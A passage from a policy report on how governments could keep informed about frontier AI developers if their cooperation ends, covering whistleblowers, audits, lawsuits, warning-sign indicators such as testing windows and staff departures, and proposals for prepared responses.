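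But a victim has only the evidence from its own side of the incident, and may keep quiet to avoid alarming its customers. Victims also cannot report a near miss that never left the developer's network.

### Lawsuits

Courts can make an unwilling company produce its records. Once a lawsuit is under way, plaintiffs can demand relevant emails, test results and drafts, and question staff under oath. A company that expects a lawsuit must also preserve relevant evidence.

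Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, Tech Policy Press reported in October. If the cases proceed, the states could ask what OpenAI's tests had found about dangerous medical advice or conversations about suicide, who saw the results and why the company launched anyway. Records about an internal model's hacking skills would be harder to get, because a plaintiff can generally demand only what is relevant to its claims.

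Disclosure through litigation is slow. Minnesota sued the tobacco industry in 1994, and a 1998 settlement opened tens of millions of pages of company documents to the public. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, testified about a 52-page memo in which he had accused Sam Altman of a pattern of lying. The testimony became public in November 2025, two years after the board dismissed Altman. Judges often keep trade secrets sealed, and a company can settle before the most damaging documents come out.

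Lawsuits are therefore better at establishing whether a company lied than at warning anyone in time. They could still deter lying, since a manager who writes a misleading safety report has to consider that a lawyer may later read internal emails about it.

### What each source could replace

| Source | Instrument it could partly replace | How soon it could help | If the developer's goodwill ended |
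|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Incident reports and model cards' accounts of internal use | Hours, or never | Some would still speak, but the company could restrict what they know |
| Auditors hired by the developer | Model cards and companies' reports on their own commitments | Weeks to months | The audit would end with the contract unless a law required it |
| Researchers testing released models | Government testing and some claims in model cards | Days or weeks after launch | Testing would continue unless the company closed accounts |
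| Cloud and chip suppliers | Disclosures about the scale of training | Weeks, if a law required reports | Records would remain, but officials might need a legal order |
| Customers and victims | Incident reports | Days, if they notice | Reports would continue |
| Lawsuits | Incident reports and checks on past promises | Years | Courts could still compel evidence |

None of these sources can reliably reveal, early on, the capabilities of a model used only inside a company. Researchers and customers have no access to it, a supplier sees only the electricity and the chips, and a court case usually begins after the harm. An auditor could examine the model with the company's consent, or under a law that covered internal models. Without either, a government would depend on an employee noticing a problem, understanding it and taking the risk of reporting it.

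## Warning signs and responses prepared in advance

Governments can watch for signs, called signposts in assumption-based planning, that developers' cooperation is weakening. Each signpost needs a figure that someone can look up, and seven signposts are practical today.

| Sign | Where the figure comes from | Recent reading | Innocent explanations for a bad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days from a model's release to its safety report | Launch announcements and the date on the report | 0 for GPT-6.2 in November 2026, 42 for Grok 4 in 2025 | The company considers the model experimental or a minor update |
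| Share of leading models that a government institute tested before release | Model cards, institutes' reports and company surveys | Two of the five companies that answered a 2026 survey named a government tester | The institute was too busy, or another government intervened |
| Length of the testing window | Institutes' own records | At least five working days for GPT-6.2 Astra | Tests have become faster, or testers wanted a nearly finished model |
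| Number of government test results published | Institutes' websites | AISI published results in December 2026, while the American centre has paused its reports | The work is classified, or the institute lacks staff |
| Changes to safety policies | Saved copies of company websites | Four leading companies have weakened or dropped pledges to pause | The company learned something, or the change makes the policy stricter |
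| Missed pledge dates | The text of each pledge | None due yet under the White House accord, whose first deadline is 31 December 2026 | Careful work took longer than expected |
| Departures of safety staff | Press reports and former employees' posts | At least four from OpenAI around October 2026 | Ordinary turnover |

### How to read the figures

Even the first figure depends on what counts as a release. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google said the mode ran on the older model, so the existing safety evaluations applied. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card, which suggests that customers had already been using a new model. An official who accepted Google's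 account would have recorded no delay.

The share of tested models comes from the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's July index. OpenAI named both AISI and the American centre as testers of GPT-5.5, and Anthropic named AISI. Google DeepMind and Meta named only private testers, and the Chinese developer Z.ai had commissioned no outside tests. Google DeepMind listed only some of its testers, so the share of two out of five is a minimum.

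In the same survey, two companies chose "more than two weeks" as the longest time they had given an outside tester, which means 15 working days at most. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's Code of Practice, but notes that a model may change significantly in that time.

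A fall in published results may be due to government decisions rather than developers' choices. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Trump administration officials told the American centre to pause its public reports while they implemented the June order. OpenAI wrote in its survey answers that some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private. Anyone who tracks this sign should also record who decided not to publish.

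Outsiders can track policy changes without a company's help. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists companies' policies and when they were published and updated. Open Terms Archive, which records changes to online terms, checks 56 documents from 12 AI services twice a day, though many of these govern what customers may do. Someone still has to judge whether a new version is weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 companies' policies, gave them a median score of about 18%, and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. A company with a vague policy seldom needs to change it, so a long period without changes offers little reassurance.

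Pledge deadlines raise a similar problem. Gallagher writes that xAI published a draft safety policy in February 2025 that was mostly placeholders, and a fuller version six months after its deadline. A tracker that checked only whether a document existed would have missed the delay.

Departures are the hardest sign to interpret. *One week in AI safety* (2026) noted in February that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, had resigned with a warning that "the world is in peril", and that half of xAI's 12 co-founders had left. Sharma planned to write poetry, and founders leave for many reasons unrelated to safety. Outsiders also often don't know how large a team is, so they can't tell whether six resignations came from a team of 300, which would be ordinary, or a team of 20, which would be alarming.

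### Signs that share a cause

Three warning signs are much stronger evidence than one, but only if they are independent. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a developer is withdrawing its cooperation, and each sign is three times as likely to appear if the developer is withdrawing as if it is not. One sign raises the chance to 25%, and three independent signs raise it to 75%. But if a single late model card explains all three, the chance stays close to 25%.

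The White House request of September 2026 could have affected three warning signs at once. Any model that AISI did not receive because of the request would have lowered the share of models tested, had a testing window of zero days and produced no results to publish. Officials can reduce the risk of counting one decision as several separate warnings by grouping signs according to who supplies the figure and whose decision could change it.

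Developers also tend to stop supplying figures as they become less cooperative. Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index did not answer its survey, including all three that received failing grades. The two are partly linked because answering the survey is one of the index's 37 indicators. Even so, an average of the answers would have described the more open companies. If the least open of the five that answered stopped doing so next year, the average would improve.

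A figure still missing after its due date should count as a bad reading. At least some warning signs should come from records kept by someone other than the developer, such as AISI's log of when it received each model.

### One rule from start to finish

Somebody also has to be responsible for responding to a bad reading. The UK could build a rule on the length of AISI's testing window, because the institute knows when it received a model and everyone knows when the model launched:

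> If a frontier developer launches a model after giving AISI fewer than five working days of access to it with safeguards off, AISI's director must notify the AI minister within two working days. Within ten working days of that notice, the minister must ask the developer for a written explanation, tell Parliament that the model was not fully tested, and stop government departments from adopting it until AISI has tested the version on sale.

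A model that the developer never provides counts as zero days. The minister could take all three steps without a new law, since they involve only asking a question, informing Parliament and deciding what the government buys.

The five-day threshold is a compromise. A 20-day threshold would probably flag almost every launch, and the minister would soon ignore the warnings. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra for at least five working days and ran a demanding test in that time.

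Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September 2026, and AISI had not received the model. Counting from that date, the director's notice would have been due by 3 September and the minister's response by 17 September, a week before Politico reported the White House's request. The minister might have learned from Anthropic's written reason to take the matter up with Washington instead of the company. The purchasing ban would not have affected Mythos, which was open only to selected American organisations, but it would have covered Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards.

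The minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied Washington, and access returned in October. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan was "very confident" of testing the latest models, but added that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Proposals for early warning and advance planning

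Two proposals from 2026 would assign responses in advance on a larger scale. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Company staff, contractors, independent researchers and government testers would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would pass each report to the standing working group for that type of threat: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group would already have a playbook, with steps such as isolating a network or revoking access, so officials would know in a crisis whose job it was to respond.

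Mehta also suggests a way to combine fixed thresholds with judgement. A public index would track how fast frontier AI is advancing. Officials would have to respond to it publicly and give their reasons, but keep the final decision. Measurements from the past few weeks or quarters would set the normal level of precaution, and a single dangerous test result could raise it immediately.

The proposal assumes that major developers comply and defers the question of those that don't to future work. If developers stopped cooperating, the clearinghouse would lose many of its best sources, though independent researchers and government testers could still report what they found.

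*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry of response plans. A public authority would maintain a set of scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file a plan for each one. Each plan would state what triggers a response, what the organisation would do and what resources it had committed. The authority would look for gaps and overlaps in the plans, and an organisation could lose a bond if its trigger was met and it failed to act.

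In one scenario, a leading developer could stop giving models to AISI. If three rivals wrote in their plans that they would then do the same, governments would know in advance that one exit could lead to others. Companies might hide such intentions, but the plans could still reveal that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre each expected the other to warn the public. Mengesha thinks a basic registry would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises.

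Both proposals depend on information reaching the right people. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise calls for the organisations that hold test results, records of commitments and incident reports to share them with each other.

### Keeping cooperation alive

Shaping actions make it less likely that cooperation will end. One is legal protection for companies that share information. Mehta proposes penalising officials who use safety reports for other purposes, and keeping model weights and user data out of the reports. Governments could also clarify that competition law allows developers to compare safety findings. The protection should have limits, because a law that kept test results out of court would remove one of the few ways to punish a company for lying about them.

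Secure facilities can ease worries about theft. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the American centre planned to test those companies' models in classified environments. A company has less reason to refuse to share a model without safeguards if it can do so in a secure building, though classification can make the results harder to publish.

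Developers would lose less by cooperating if their rivals followed the same terms. If Northlight, the hypothetical developer, waits three weeks for testers and its rival does not, Northlight loses three weeks of sales. A common minimum testing window would remove that disadvantage, but companies can plan for one only if they know the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the unpublished American framework favours the large companies that have read it, since officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

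### Preparing for its end

Hedging actions prepare a government in case developers stop cooperating. The UK could draft a short bill that lets AISI demand a model and its test records, so that Parliament would not have to write one during a crisis. If developers knew about the draft, it would also be a shaping action, because they could help keep it from becoming law by cooperating. Mehta recommends that such powers expire unless legislators renew them, so that a later government would not automatically inherit powers it could misuse.

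Training inspectors takes longer than drafting a bill, and governments compete with developers to hire the same people. Three contributors to the guide to California's law by Ziosi and co-authors have since changed jobs, one joining the state's Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI.

Independent testers need money that does not come from developers. In its survey answers, OpenAI listed only the American centre, AISI and METR as outside testers with no financial ties to it. METR did not evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity. If both government institutes lost access, METR would be the only tester left on that list, and it was already short of capacity. Public funding could pay for more staff and computing time, which testers could at least use on models already on sale.

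### False alarms, gaming and inaction

Suppose five developers each launch a model every ten weeks, and 10% of launches miss the five-day threshold for innocent reasons. With 26 launches a year, the minister would get two or three false alarms. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards. Requiring two misses in a row by the same company would reduce false alarms to about one every four years, if the misses were unrelated, but it would also delay the response to a real withdrawal by ten weeks. The minister could instead ask for a written reason after the first miss and save the purchasing ban for the second.

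Developers can also meet a threshold without improving what it is supposed to measure. Northlight could deliver its model exactly five days before launch and allow testers too few queries to learn much. One of Mehta's measures multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two factors between 0 and 1, one for the model's autonomy and one for its reach. A company that rated a model's autonomy at 0.4 instead of 0.8 would halve the score without changing the model. Mehta would have companies disclose a second score, calculated from standard tables, so that outsiders could see the difference.

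A threshold can also influence the people who decide whether a company has crossed it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher reports that Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. A minister who wanted good relations with Washington could put similar pressure on AISI, which is a reason for the institute to publish its log of arrival dates automatically.

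Some thresholds have little effect because nobody enforces them. xAI's August 2025 policy barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK test. According to Gallagher, a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the limit did not apply to that model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

Outsiders may also notice a warning sign late or be unable to act on it. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a forum post, says its writers were embarrassed to have taken so long to spot the problem, and urges more outsiders to read system cards within days of release. In June, *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, raised the reported halt in the American centre's publications. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, was still asking about the centre's halted publications on Chinese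 models. Neither letter could by itself make the centre resume publishing.

The British rule would be harder to ignore if AISI's notice went to Parliament automatically unless the minister published a reason for stopping it. AISI and the minister's office could also rehearse the rule once a year with an invented case, to check that the log is up to date and that the people responsible know what to do.
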